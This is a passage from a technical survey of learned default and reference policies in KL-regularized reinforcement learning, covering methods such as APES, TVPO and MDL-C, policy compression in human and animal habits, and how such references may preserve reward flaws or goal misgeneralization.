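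*ASPiRe* (Xu, Veloso and Song, 2022) replaced the single skill prior with a library of priors, each learned from a specialized dataset. The agent learns how much weight to give each prior in the penalty, and it learned new tasks faster this way. However, learning the weights allows training to weaken restraint that freezing had protected. If only one prior in the library is cautious, training can shift weight away from it.

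### How much the high level should see

SPiRL's skill prior sees only the current state, so it cannot learn habits that depend on the past, such as not entering the same corridor twice. Salter and colleagues studied how much history such a reference should receive. Their theorem about transfer compares the distribution of inputs in the old tasks, p, with that in the new ones, q. If c is a subset of the inputs b, then

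KL(p(b)‖q(b)) ≥ KL(p(c)‖q(c)).

This follows from the data-processing inequality, because leaving out inputs transforms the data. But with fewer inputs, the reference may imitate the agent less closely.

APES, the method of Salter and colleagues, learns a mask that multiplies each input by a weight between 0 and 1. Training rewards a close fit to the behaviour and penalizes the entropy of the weights, which concentrates them on a few inputs. Salter and colleagues concede that weights near zero do not remove an input completely, so the theorems apply only approximately.

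The APES experiments used a maze of corridors and a robot arm that stacks blocks. Scripted demonstrators supplied the skills by running through two corridors in any order or stacking two blocks with the lighter one on top. The researchers then froze the low level and the high-level reference and trained a new high-level policy. The table gives average returns over seven random seeds.

| High-level reference | Two corridors (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) |
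|---|---|---|---|
| APES: last 20 steps, learned weights | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |
| Last 20 steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Last step and current observation | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Current observation only | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| None | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

Scores were highest with a short history, as expected from the trade-off, and APES scored higher than every fixed choice. APES attended mainly to the agent's recent actions. In the maze, it imitated the demonstrated behaviour almost as closely as the reference with the full 20 steps did (a divergence of 0.16 nats against 0.11).

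Salter and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar inputs caused the losses by starting the new high-level policy from one trained on the old tasks, so that early behaviour changed less. References with more inputs generally gained more from this, which supports this explanation. The trend was much weaker in the four-corridor task, where more frequent rewards guided the agent.

Hierarchy also mattered here. A flat reference given the last step and current observation scored only 0.06 in the two-corridor task, and the agent often stood still where corridors met. A hierarchical reference that penalized divergence in actions instead of commands scored 0.75, close to the 0.80 in the table. Salter and colleagues infer that a different way of representing several choices might make hierarchy unnecessary.

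In the experiment in the bottom row of the table, all six agents had the same frozen low level, but the arm never stacked a block without a high-level reference. With APES, it mostly tried to stack lighter blocks on heavier ones early in training, so the high-level reference had transferred something closer to a rule about what to do than a way of moving. The experiment does not show how well this rule would hold if the reward favoured a different order, because the new task rewarded the same order as before.

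Learned weights bring back a problem with rare situations. If a warning light changes the demonstrator's behaviour only once in a thousand runs, using it as an input barely improves the average fit. APES may therefore give it almost no weight, and the agent would then incur an extra penalty for responding to it.

### A planner as the reference

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) uses a planner as the reference, without latent skills. Before each action, the planner generates many short action sequences, some from a learned policy and some from random noise. It simulates them in a learned world model, weights them exponentially by predicted return, and repeats the process a few times. The learned policy is trained to maximize reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the planner's choices. Because the stored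 choices come from older and newer versions of the planner, the method fits a separate network to them and uses that network as the reference.

The framework includes two earlier methods as extremes. With c = 0 the policy ignores the planner, as in TD-MPC2, and with an infinite c it only imitates the planner, as in BMPC. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, the typical final return was 255 for TD-MPC2, 590 for BMPC, 723 with c = 1 and 744 with c = 9. The uncertainty intervals for these returns overlap, but results differ greatly on some tasks. In one balancing task, the two earlier methods scored 66 and 87, while c = 9 scored 690. On easier tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, BMPC and the new method performed about equally. Serra-Gomez and colleagues list the need to tune c as a limitation.

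This penalty pulls the policy towards reward. In an idealized single decision, the planner turns the current policy π into π·exp(r/τ)/Z, where τ sets how strongly it favours high returns. The best policy under the penalty is then proportional to

π(a) · exp( r(a)/τ + r(a)/c ).

Raising c removes the second term but leaves the first. Repeated rounds can therefore make a rare but overrated outcome common however large c is, as refitting does in Distral's single-task case. The penalty also applies only to the policy that proposes actions, while the planner chooses the actions the robot carries out.

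## What makes a default policy good: distance and simplicity

In the methods described so far, designers decide largely by judgment and experiment what the default policy sees, how it is built and when it stops learning. In two papers, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues looked for general principles. One evaluates a default policy by its distance from the policies that solve each task. The other also penalizes the default policy's complexity.

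### Distance from the optimal policy

*Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) calls a default policy α-optimal if its total variation distance from the task's optimal policy is at most α(s) in every state s. Every task of this kind has an optimal policy that takes a single best action in each state, and the distance from that policy is the probability that the default gives to the other actions. A default that takes the best action 70% of the time has α = 0.3, and a uniform default over n actions has α = 1 − 1/n.

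Their agent maximizes

V(π) − c · (average over states of KL(π0‖π)),

where V(π) is the expected return. This reverses the divergence used in Distral and most later methods. The agent pays for giving too little probability to actions that the default takes, and very little for adding new ones. With a uniform default, the penalty grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, which keeps the agent from abandoning an action too early.

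The main theorem assumes a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients, c below 1, and a separate adjustable score for every action in every state. Training must also be able to start in any state. Once the gradient is small enough, the policy's shortfall from the optimal return is at most

c · D · κ/(1 − γ), with κ(s) = 2n(1 − α(s)) / (2n(1 − α(s)) − 1).

The κ in the bound is the average of κ(s) over all states. D measures how hard exploration is: it is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts there. If c is chosen to bring the shortfall down to ε, the number of gradient steps that suffices is

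80 · κ² · D² · N² · n² / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²),

where N is the number of states. The quality of the default enters only through κ. With four actions and the same α in every state, the effect is as follows:

| Default's probability for the best action | κ | Bound on steps, relative to a uniform default |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 25% (uniform) | 2 | 1 |
| 15% | 6 | 9 |
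| 12.5% or less | No bound | No bound |

A bad default can remove the guarantee, but even a perfect one cuts the bound by less than a factor of four, however many actions there are. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the gains over a uniform default are relatively small. The bound is also very loose. For nine states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows up to ten trillion steps with a uniform default, so it is useful for comparing defaults but not for predicting training times. Another version of the bound applies when the agent also starts training from the default. It is proportional to the average α and shrinks towards zero as the default approaches the optimum, so in theory a good default helps more as a starting point than as a penalty.

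### The action most tasks agree on

For a family of tasks, the natural target is the default with the smallest average distance from the optimal policies. Let ξ(s,a) be the share of tasks whose best action in state s is a. The average distance is 1 − Σ ξ(s,a)·π0(a|s), which is smallest when the default always takes the action that is best in the most tasks. Suppose the best action at a junction is to go right in seven tasks out of ten and left in the other three. The best default always goes right, and its average distance is 0.3. A Distral-style average, which goes right 70% of the time, has an average distance of 0.42.

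Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that a default beats a uniform one in expectation if its average distance is below 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 at the junction. This condition seems too generous, because their coefficient κ rises so steeply for bad defaults that the minority of tasks can lose more than the majority gains. With the 70/30 default, κ is 1.56 for tasks that go right and 6 for tasks that go left. The average across tasks is 2.9, worse than the uniform default's 2. For the default that always goes right, the theorem gives no bound for tasks that go left.

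Total variation policy optimization (TVPO) turns the idea into an algorithm:

1. Start with a uniform default.
2. Draw a task and train a new policy on it, holding the default fixed.
3. In each state, record the action that the trained policy favours most, and update the running shares ξ.
4. Make the default proportional to exp(ξ(s,a)/τ), lower the temperature τ, and return to step 2.

The temperature τ keeps the default from becoming nearly deterministic after only a few tasks. In the experiments, τ was exp(−k/10) after k tasks. If the first five tasks all go right at the junction, the default goes right there 84% of the time. If 70% of the first thirty tasks go right, it goes right 99.97% of the time. A second theorem shows that as the number of tasks grows, the learned default's average distance approaches the best possible, to within twice the average error of the trained policies.

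### KL methods as approximations

By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation distance, so a default with a small average KL divergence from the optimal policies is also close to them in total variation. On this basis, Moskovitz and colleagues treat Distral and the method of Galashov and colleagues as approximations to TVPO.

The approximation can still lead to a different default. According to an appendix to the paper, both measures have the same minimizer, but this is true only where the tasks agree. At the junction, the 70/30 average minimizes the mean of KL(πᵢ‖π0), as in Distral. The default that always goes right has infinite divergence from the tasks that go left.

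KL methods also usually fit the default to task policies that are still being trained. Early in training, these policies are far from optimal and inconsistent with one another, so the default learns their mistakes. TVPO instead fits the default only after each task is solved.

The experiments used a small tree in which the agent chose the left or right branch at each step. Only leaves in one distant subtree could hold a reward, and their positions changed from task to task. All optimal policies therefore took the same path to that subtree and differed only inside it. Each method had 20 runs of five tasks, with 80,000 steps per task. TVPO solved the tasks more consistently than agents with a uniform default, an entropy bonus or no penalty. In a version with sparser rewards, it also did better than Distral and two other methods with KL-trained defaults.

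After five tasks, all the learned defaults favoured the correct branch at the root, but the KL-trained ones favoured it less strongly. Delaying the default's training within each task raised the average final reward of one KL method, though the reward fell slightly when the default got too few updates. This supports the explanation that poor policies from early in each task make the default worse. However, the tree suits TVPO well because the tasks have the same correct choices until the last few.

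### Coverage

Recent theory on language models measures a reference by its coverage instead. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the average number of responses one must draw to get an optimal one. With a single best action, coverage is 1/(1 − α). The two measures differ most for poor references. A reference that takes the best action once in a hundred draws and one that takes it once in a million both have α close to 1, but their coverage values are 100 and one million.

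Learning can be slow even when the starting model has good coverage. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six draws on average to produce the best response, yet plain policy-gradient training takes exponentially many steps to approach the optimum. Reward rises throughout, but training at first shifts probability to good but suboptimal responses, and the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. This happens even with exact gradients, and for any weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model.

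The direction of the divergence helps explain why the penalty fails there. Suppose the reference gives the best response a probability of one sixth, and the agent lowers this to one in a million and scales up the others by the same factor. The usual divergence, KL(π‖π0), is only 0.18 nats. The reversed divergence, KL(π0‖π), which appears in the theorem of Moskovitz and colleagues, is 1.85 nats and keeps growing as the probability falls further. The reversed divergence is therefore better at preserving useful options, but it penalizes new behaviour only lightly.

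Coverage matters because agents have to find good behaviour by trying things. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves for a simple class of models that poor coverage can force any algorithm to draw a very large number of samples from the model, even if it needs few reward labels. By contrast, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) assumes that the learner can sample the result of any action in any state on demand. The number of samples that suffices then doesn't depend on the reference.

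### Charging for the reference's own complexity

A default can be close to the optimal policies of past tasks because it has memorized them, and it may then mislead the agent on the next task. Galashov and colleagues prevent this by withholding inputs from the default. MDL-C, the method Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2023) present in *Minimum Description Length Control*, instead gives the default all the inputs and penalizes its complexity. It draws on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

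Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, who use MDL-C to model human habits, give the plainest version of the objective:

expected reward − c · [ L(π0) + L(π|π0) ].

L(π|π0) is the length of a description of the agent's policy for a reader who already knows the default. The KL divergence measures this length because it is the average number of extra nats needed to record the agent's actions in a code designed for the default. L(π0) is the length of a description of the default itself. Without this term, the default could copy the agent.

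To estimate L(π0), MDL-C gives each weight of the default's network a probability distribution instead of a single value. If ν is the distribution over all the weights and p is a prior chosen in advance, the description length is KL(ν‖p). Weights that must be precise add more to this length. With a standard normal prior, for example, a normally distributed weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01 adds about 4.6 nats, while a weight whose distribution matches the prior adds nothing.

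MDL-C combines a prior that favours weights near zero with variational dropout, which multiplies the weights by random noise during training and learns how much noise to apply to each one. The complexity penalty falls as the noise grows. If the default policy predicts the agent's actions just as well with a very noisy weight, that weight carries almost no information and can be removed. Training can therefore remove an input from the default policy without a designer choosing to hide it.

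The version for tasks that arrive one after another has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the new task, with a penalty for departing from the current default.
2. Store the trained policy's action probabilities in a dataset that persists across tasks.
3. Refit the default's weight distribution ν by minimizing (1/η)·KL(ν‖p) + Σ E[KL(πᵢ‖π0)], where the sum runs over the stored data and η sets how much simplicity counts.

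With few tasks, the complexity term keeps the default policy simple. As the dataset grows, prediction errors carry more weight and the default can become more detailed. The penalty in step 1 uses the reversed divergence, as in TVPO, so the code-length interpretation strictly applies only to step 3.

### What the guarantee covers

Moskovitz and colleagues compare the sequence of learned defaults with the best single weight distribution ν* that one could have chosen with hindsight. Over K tasks, the average excess loss is at most

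(KL(ν*‖p) + 1) · ln(1/δ)/√K,

where the loss is the divergence of the optimal policy from the default, and δ is the smallest probability that the default ever gives to an optimal action. The result assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Combined with the earlier theorem on α, it yields a bound on how many steps the agent needs for each task. A simpler ν* gives a better bound.

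The loss can never exceed ln(1/δ), so the guarantee is uninformative until √K exceeds KL(ν*‖p) + 1. If the best default takes 10 nats to describe, this requires more than 121 tasks, while the sequential experiments used three or four. The bound is also relative to the best default, which remains far from many of the tasks if they disagree.

The argument for this particular prior is based on the assumption that tasks form clusters and that the parameters of their optimal policies follow normal distributions. Under this assumption, shrinking the estimated parameters towards zero after few tasks gives a smaller average error than using them unchanged. Moskovitz and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation because the parameters of real tasks are probably correlated.

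### Navigation and simulated bodies

In a grid of four connected rooms, agents first trained with goals in two rooms and then had to reach goals in the other two. In a second test, the goal signal first marked the rewarded corner and later marked the unrewarded one. The table gives the total reward lost in the second phase relative to an ideal agent, in thousands, with standard errors.

| Method | New goals | Reversed signal |
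|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus only | 125 ± 18 | 88 ± 16 |
| Learned default, no restriction | 177 ± 11 | 104 ± 22 |
| Dropout on the agent, no default | 148 ± 19 | 82 ± 20 |
| Learned default, goal hidden by hand | 123 ± 25 | 77 ± 29 |
| MDL-C | 108 ± 24 | 51 ± 17 |

An unrestricted default policy was worse than having no default in both tests. MDL-C had the lowest losses, but its lead over the default that was not given the goal is within the uncertainty. MDL-C's default learned much the same restriction by itself, ignoring the goal and the previous reward and relying on the agent's position and last move.

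A map of the divergence in each square shows that the unrestricted default matched the agent almost perfectly, which left hardly any penalty. MDL-C's default was close to uniform at the doorways, where the right direction depends on the goal, and the divergence was highest there. Penalizing the default's complexity can therefore keep the divergence penalty from vanishing, but the remaining penalty falls mainly on responding to the goal, as it does when designers hide the goal from the default by hand.

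Moskovitz and colleagues also tested MDL-C on two simulated bodies, a two-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole. When one agent learned all of a body's tasks at once, MDL-C's total loss was 10% lower than soft actor-critic's on the walker and 6% lower on the cart. On the walker, MDL-C's default policy ignored the task label and several measures of speed. Hiding the same inputs by hand produced only part of the improvement, so the complexity penalty must do more than select inputs. Distral performed nearly as well as MDL-C when the tasks were learned together, but much worse when they arrived in sequence.

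In the sequential tests, an unrestricted default copied the last task. After learning only to balance a pole that was already upright, an agent with this default never learned to swing the pole up. MDL-C improved as it trained on more tasks. However, its penalty weight adjusted automatically to meet a target divergence and tended to shrink during training, so the default guided the agent early on and later left it freer to specialize.

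### Simple action sequences

Instead of simplifying the default's network, one can reward behaviour that is itself simple. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, reward agents for sequences of actions that are easy to compress. One agent, SPAC, has a learned reference that predicts the next action from the previous ones:

reward − c · [ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) − ln π0(aₜ|previous actions) ].

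This default has information asymmetry, since it sees past actions but not the state. The other agent, LZ-SAC, replaces the learned predictor with LZ4, a standard file-compression program. The agent is penalized for the extra length each new action adds to the compressed record of its recent actions. LZ4 never changes, so the measure of simplicity cannot adapt to the agent's habits.

LZ-SAC learned faster than soft actor-critic on most of eight simulated control tasks and as fast on the rest. SPAC did well on two tasks but earned about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopping, running and walking tasks. Saanum and colleagues attribute these lower returns to SPAC having to learn its predictor from scratch. SPAC's behaviour was simpler, however, and it earned the most reward per bit of information in its actions on five tasks, while LZ-SAC earned the most on the other three.

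LZ-SAC had the highest return at every level of noise added to the agents' observations. But its return fell to 28% of its noise-free value, about the same relative drop as soft actor-critic's, so a large part of its advantage came from its higher return without noise.

Saanum and colleagues note that a powerful enough sequence model could learn to predict complicated behaviour, which would then no longer incur a penalty. They suggest also penalizing the description length of the model's weights, as MDL-C does with its L(π0) term.

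### Simplicity and shared flaws

All these measures define a good default by the rewards the designers wrote. Suppose a delivery robot can save time by driving across a flower bed, and no task's reward accounts for the flowers. The optimal policy crosses the bed in every task. A default that always crosses it has α = 0 there and gets the best possible κ. A trusted policy that crosses once in a million decisions has α = 0.999999, for which the theorem gives no bound. Its coverage is also poor, because it takes about a million draws to produce a crossing. This can slow learning, which is what designers would want when the reward is wrong.

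A complexity penalty does little to remove such a flaw. Suppose any habit takes 50 nats to describe. If the default would otherwise give even odds to crossing or going round, learning to cross saves 0.69 nats at each bed, so the total saving exceeds the description length after 73 beds. Suppose the robot must also stop for people, which happens once in a thousand steps. Learning exactly when to stop saves only 0.0079 nats per step on average, so it takes about 6,300 steps to save 50 nats. Until then, the penalty favors a simpler default that predicts crossing the beds but not when the robot will stop for people.

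A flaw that only a few tasks share is diluted in the default policy, but not necessarily rare. If one task in ten rewards the shortcut, a default that ignores the task still takes it 10% of the time. TVPO's default follows the majority and, after thirty tasks, would take the shortcut about once in ten million decisions. But TVPO reverses the usual divergence, which makes the penalty for taking the shortcut much smaller. An agent that takes it 90% of the time incurs a penalty of 2.3c, compared with about 14c under the usual divergence.

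None of these experiments trained a default on a faulty reward, so the evidence is indirect. The reversed-signal test supports simplicity, because MDL-C's default had dropped the goal signal and so did not keep applying the old rule when the signal's meaning changed. A test in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* counts against it. Moskovitz and colleagues trained an agent on two goals, one more frequent than the other, and then removed the network that produces the task policy. The remaining default ignored the signal and always went to the more frequent goal. It would have done so even if the rarer goal had been a safety instruction.

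Simplicity can favour odd solutions. SPAC's walker pushed itself along mostly with its left leg and held some joints at a constant setting. This gait earned reward and was easy to predict, but it was probably not what someone asking for walking would want.

Research on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from training that seemed to go well, gives a more general reason for concern. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a proxy can be easier to learn than the intended goal because it depends on simpler features. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the cheese is nearly always in the corner. An agent that learns to go to the corner scores almost as well in training as one that learns to go to the cheese, because mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare. Neither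 paper is about learned defaults, but a default fitted to such an agent would also be trained on few such mazes, and a preference for short descriptions would favour going to the corner whenever that rule is simpler.

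## Habit and policy compression in people

Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that people and animals also act under a penalty with a learned reference, a hypothesis called policy compression. Under this hypothesis, the brain seeks reward but is penalised for the amount of information it uses to link situations to actions. The reference policy is the person's or animal's own average behaviour. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the example of doctors who could tailor treatment to every patient but often prescribe something that works reasonably well for most, because it takes less effort.

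### The reward-complexity frontier

Researchers in this field call the mutual information between state and action policy complexity. The reward-complexity frontier is the curve showing the highest average reward possible at each level of complexity. Its slope at any point is the reward gained per additional nat of complexity, which equals the penalty weight c. Each policy on the frontier is the average behaviour reweighted by exponentiated reward, as in the Blahut-Arimoto alternation.

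The theory's main prediction is perseveration, the tendency to repeat actions that were common before even when a different action is better in the present state. This example adapts a task from *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024). An experimenter shows three pictures equally often and offers three keys. Key A is correct for two pictures and key B for the third, and each correct press earns one point. With c = 0.5, the best policy presses A 95% of the time for the first two pictures and B 74% of the time for the third. It never presses C, so all its mistakes on the third picture are presses of A. With a fixed uniform reference and the same c, the agent would press A and C about 11% of the time each on the third picture. Above c = 1.44, the compressed policy always presses A.

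A person's mistakes can therefore reveal which reference policy they use. Someone who is just careless should press equally bad keys equally often, while someone who compresses their policy should favour the key that is usually right.

### Testing for perseveration

Lai and Gershman point out that earlier tests of the theory reanalysed data from existing experiments. In one data set, 91 people learned which key went with each of three or six pictures. In another, 1,000 players of an online game reported either which way leaves on the screen were moving or which way they were pointing. The frontier's predictions of each person's reward from their policy complexity correlated with actual rewards at 0.91 and 0.96. Part of this agreement is automatic, since answering correctly raises both reward and complexity.

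A more specific test is how much weight people give to their past choices. The formula for the optimal policy gives the logarithm of average behaviour a weight of exactly 1. When the weight could vary between people, it fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the learners and 96% of the players. However, the analysis estimated average behaviour from a moving window of only five trials, so it measured the influence of recent choices more than that of long-standing habits. People with low policy complexity also earned less than the frontier allows and tended to perseverate more than the theory predicts.

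Lai and Gershman then designed three tasks to produce perseveration, and 200 people completed all of them online. Each task had three pictures and three keys and compared two conditions. The table gives effect sizes, which are average differences between conditions or keys divided by the standard deviation of those differences across people.

| Change between conditions | Policy complexity | Average reward | Bias towards the common key |
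|---|---|---|---|
| One picture appears three times as often as each of the others | No clear change | Higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key becomes correct for all three pictures | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| Time limit falls from 2 seconds to 1 | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | 0.32 |

In the first task, people who made a mistake on one of the rarer pictures tended to press the key that was correct for the frequent picture, although the other wrong key earned the same reward. In the second, two pictures each had two correct keys, and people preferred the key that was also correct for every other picture. In the third, two pictures shared a correct key. Under time pressure, people pressed this key more often for the remaining picture, where it was not the best choice, but they did not make other mistakes more often.

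Lai and Gershman had predicted the effect of time pressure using an argument from their 2021 chapter on policy compression. If the brain stores each action as a code and reads the code at a constant rate, a more complex policy takes longer to carry out, so a tight deadline leaves time only for a simpler policy.

Memory load had a weaker effect. Lai and Gershman reanalysed data from 40 people who learned different numbers of pictures. At every set size, people favoured the common key when they made mistakes. The bias grew slightly as the number of pictures rose, but not steadily.

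The competing models were ordinary reinforcement learning and a version with a separate working memory. Neither includes a tendency to repeat common actions, so the experiments show that people have this tendency but not that it comes from an optimal trade-off. A simple rule of repeating frequent actions could produce similar biases.

The tendency can be useful. Among people with low policy complexity, those with a stronger bias towards the common key gained more reward when one picture became frequent (a correlation of 0.32). People with high complexity showed no such relation.

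### How much complexity people choose

Liu and colleagues tested whether people's policy complexity stays the same from task to task, as it would if they had a fixed capacity and always used all of it. They ran four experiments, with 97 to 153 people in each analysis. Complexity rose when the wait between trials was longer, when people had more pictures to learn, and when a correct answer could earn 2.5 cents instead of 0.025 cents. The effect of waiting makes sense if people care about reward per minute. When the next trial starts immediately, slow and careful answers take time that could go to further trials, but a two-second wait makes the extra thinking time matter less.

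In all four experiments, people stayed close to the frontier but used simpler policies than the ones that would have earned them the most. Liu and colleagues compared three explanations: no mental penalty for complexity, a penalty proportional to complexity, and a penalty that also includes its square. The quadratic penalty fitted best every time. If the penalty is k₁·I + k₂·I², where I is the policy complexity, the marginal penalty per nat is k₁ + 2k₂·I. This replaces the constant c, so each further distinction between situations adds a larger penalty than the last. A person with a demanding job would then have more reason to drop a rarely needed response than someone whose work is otherwise simple.

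Liu and colleagues planned the behavioural comparisons in advance but developed the cost models afterwards. In the low-reward condition, less than a cent was at stake in total, so someone motivated only by money should not have bothered to distinguish the pictures at all, but people did. The researchers therefore had to assume in their model that a correct answer in this condition was worth 75% of one in the high-reward condition.

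Uncertainty has a similar effect to low pay. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that people adopted simpler policies as the outcomes of their plans became less predictable. Models with policy compression fitted their choices best, whether the environment was unreliable, changeable or hard to control.

In everyday life, people must also think of possible actions before choosing one. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) therefore adds a limit on how many actions a person considers. Earlier research had found that people tend to think of a few generally good options, even when those options are harmful in the current situation. If a person considers n options, policy complexity cannot exceed ln n nats. In Liu and Gershman's experiment, people adjusted both the number of options they considered and the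 complexity of their policies to the task, and their reward stayed close to the best achievable. In this model, people overlook options because of a separate limit on search, whereas in the economic theory of consideration sets, the information cost itself excludes them.

### Mice, dopamine and the matching law

Gershman and Lak (2025), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, studied mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The experimenters varied the pattern's contrast and which side paid more. The mice did nearly as well as possible for their policy complexity, and their dopamine neurons responded less to reward when complexity was higher. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries a learning signal about reward, so the result is consistent with the brain subtracting a complexity penalty from reward before learning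 from it, much as a KL-regularized agent does, but does not prove it.

Animals also provide a less direct test. The matching law holds that an animal divides its choices among options in proportion to the rewards it gets from them, so an option that yields twice as much reward should be chosen twice as often. Animals usually choose the poorer option more often than the law predicts, which researchers call undermatching. *Undermatching Is a Consequence of Policy Compression* (Bari and Gershman, 2023) shows that an agent with limited policy complexity can match or undermatch but never overmatch. For example, if the better side keeps switching, the agent's average behaviour is close to an even split, and a pull towards that average shifts choices to the poorer side.

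Bari and Gershman used data from mice to confirm a new prediction about which conditions make undermatching worse. They also argue that patients with Parkinson's disease undermatch less when their dopamine levels are higher because dopamine allows more complex policies.

However, an animal could also undermatch because doing so brings in more food. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025) analyses a forager that visits each food source at a fixed rate and faces no penalty for complexity. If all sources refill in the same way, the policy that collects the most food often matches. If they refill in different ways, for example if visits disrupt one source but not another, the best policy can undermatch or overmatch, depending on which source is richer.

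*Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (2019) offers another possible explanation, attributing monkeys' departures from matching to learning at several speeds at once. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021) lists further causes, including random choice and failure to notice the better option. It also analyses a monkey task whose design ruled out overmatching except by chance, so the absence of overmatching in such a task is not evidence for compression.

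### Habit as a simple reference network

The reference in policy compression does not depend on the state, so it can only favour the same actions in every state. Many human habits, however, depend on a cue, such as the habit of reading a word on sight. Moskovitz and colleagues model such habits with MDL-C, their method for learning a simple default policy. The default policy represents habit, and the full policy represents deliberate control. Both policies are networks with the same size and inputs, and they differ mainly in the penalty on the default's complexity.

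The clearest case is the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour printed in the same or a different colour and are told either to read the word or to name the ink colour. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word names a different one. After training, the model's default policy depended only on the word, not on the ink or the instruction, and the full policy overrode it when necessary. The two policies diverged most when the agent had to name an ink colour that conflicted with the word, and the model's reaction times followed the same pattern.

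Practice can reverse which task is habitual. In one experiment, people learned to call shapes by colour names. At first the actual colours interfered with naming the shapes, but after long training the shapes interfered with naming the colours. The model showed a similar reversal after 44,000 trials.

The KL penalty also led the agent to avoid mental conflict. When it could choose between two blocks of colour naming, it preferred the one with fewer conflicting words, as people do. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that the agent is penalized whenever it overrides a habit, so it does better where its habits are usually right.

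Other simulations concern planning and judgment. In the two-step task, each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages but occasionally to the other. If a reward follows one of these rare transitions, a planner should switch its first choice, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the rewarded stage. A simple habit learner repeats the choice that came before the reward. With some settings, the full policy behaved like the planner and the default policy like the habit learner, but with many others the agent mixed both patterns, as people typically do.

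When choosing between options with several attributes, people sometimes rely on one attribute and ignore the rest. Moskovitz and colleagues' model did the same. When they reduced the penalty for departing from the default policy, the full policy weighed the attributes more evenly, while the default policy still relied on one.

One model thus reproduces findings from fields that usually have separate theories, though Moskovitz and colleagues did not train it to imitate human data. But they compared general patterns instead of fitting exact measurements, and some results depend on the choice of penalty weights. The simulations show that a learned reference policy could produce these habits, but not whether the brain contains one.

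### Learned habits and fixed defaults

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, offer a rival account in which the brain plans around a default policy without needing to refit it to each new goal. Their model favours high-reward actions but keeps a weak bias towards the default. This makes planning easier. If each action leads to a known next state s′, the reward r(s) depends only on the current state, and there is no discounting, the soft value from the first section satisfies

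exp(V(s)/c) = exp(r(s)/c) · Σ π0(a|s) · exp(V(s′)/c).

This equation is linear in exp(V/c), whereas ordinary planning has to find the best action in every state. With a fixed default, the brain can work out once where the default tends to lead and reuse this map when the goal changes. The brain would have to keep updating the map if the default kept changing. Piray and Daw use the model to explain both flexible replanning and the biases that remain, including biases in tasks that require cognitive control.

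A learned default can account for the effect of long practice on habits, which a fixed default cannot explain by itself. In experiments on contingency degradation, an animal first earns food by pressing a lever, and then the food starts to arrive whether or not it presses. Animals that were trained for longer keep pressing for longer. The agent of Moskovitz and colleagues does too, because its default gradually comes to match the pressing, and the agent is then penalized for stopping. Removing the default weakened the effect.

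A small calculation shows how strong such a habit can become. Suppose a learned reference starts with even odds of pressing and moves 1% of the way towards the agent's behaviour at each step, while the agent always presses. Then pressing becomes harmful, and its reward correctly drops to 3c below the reward for not pressing. If this change comes after 100 steps, the agent's best policy refrains from pressing 82% of the time. If it comes after 500 steps, the best policy refrains only 6% of the time at first, though the reference would slowly adapt. With a fixed, even reference, it would refrain 95% of the time in both cases.

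A reference policy trained on the agent's own past behaviour therefore favours frequent actions, whether or not they were good. Lai and Gershman's participants favoured a key partly because the experimenter had shown one picture more often, and under time pressure they pressed a commonly used key when another would have earned more reward.

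## Reference policies learned by imitating a trusted demonstrator

Once designers fit a reference policy to a trusted demonstrator and freeze it, the agent's habits can no longer change it. However, q in the event bound is then the imitator's probability of a bad event, not the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can have a small KL divergence from a good imitator and still have an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator.

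### Why closeness does not carry over

Training on demonstrations from the trusted policy τ makes KL(τ‖π0) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖π0) small. Safety depends on KL(π‖τ), which can be large even when the other two are small. KL divergence differs in this way from ordinary distances, under which two points near a third are also near each other.

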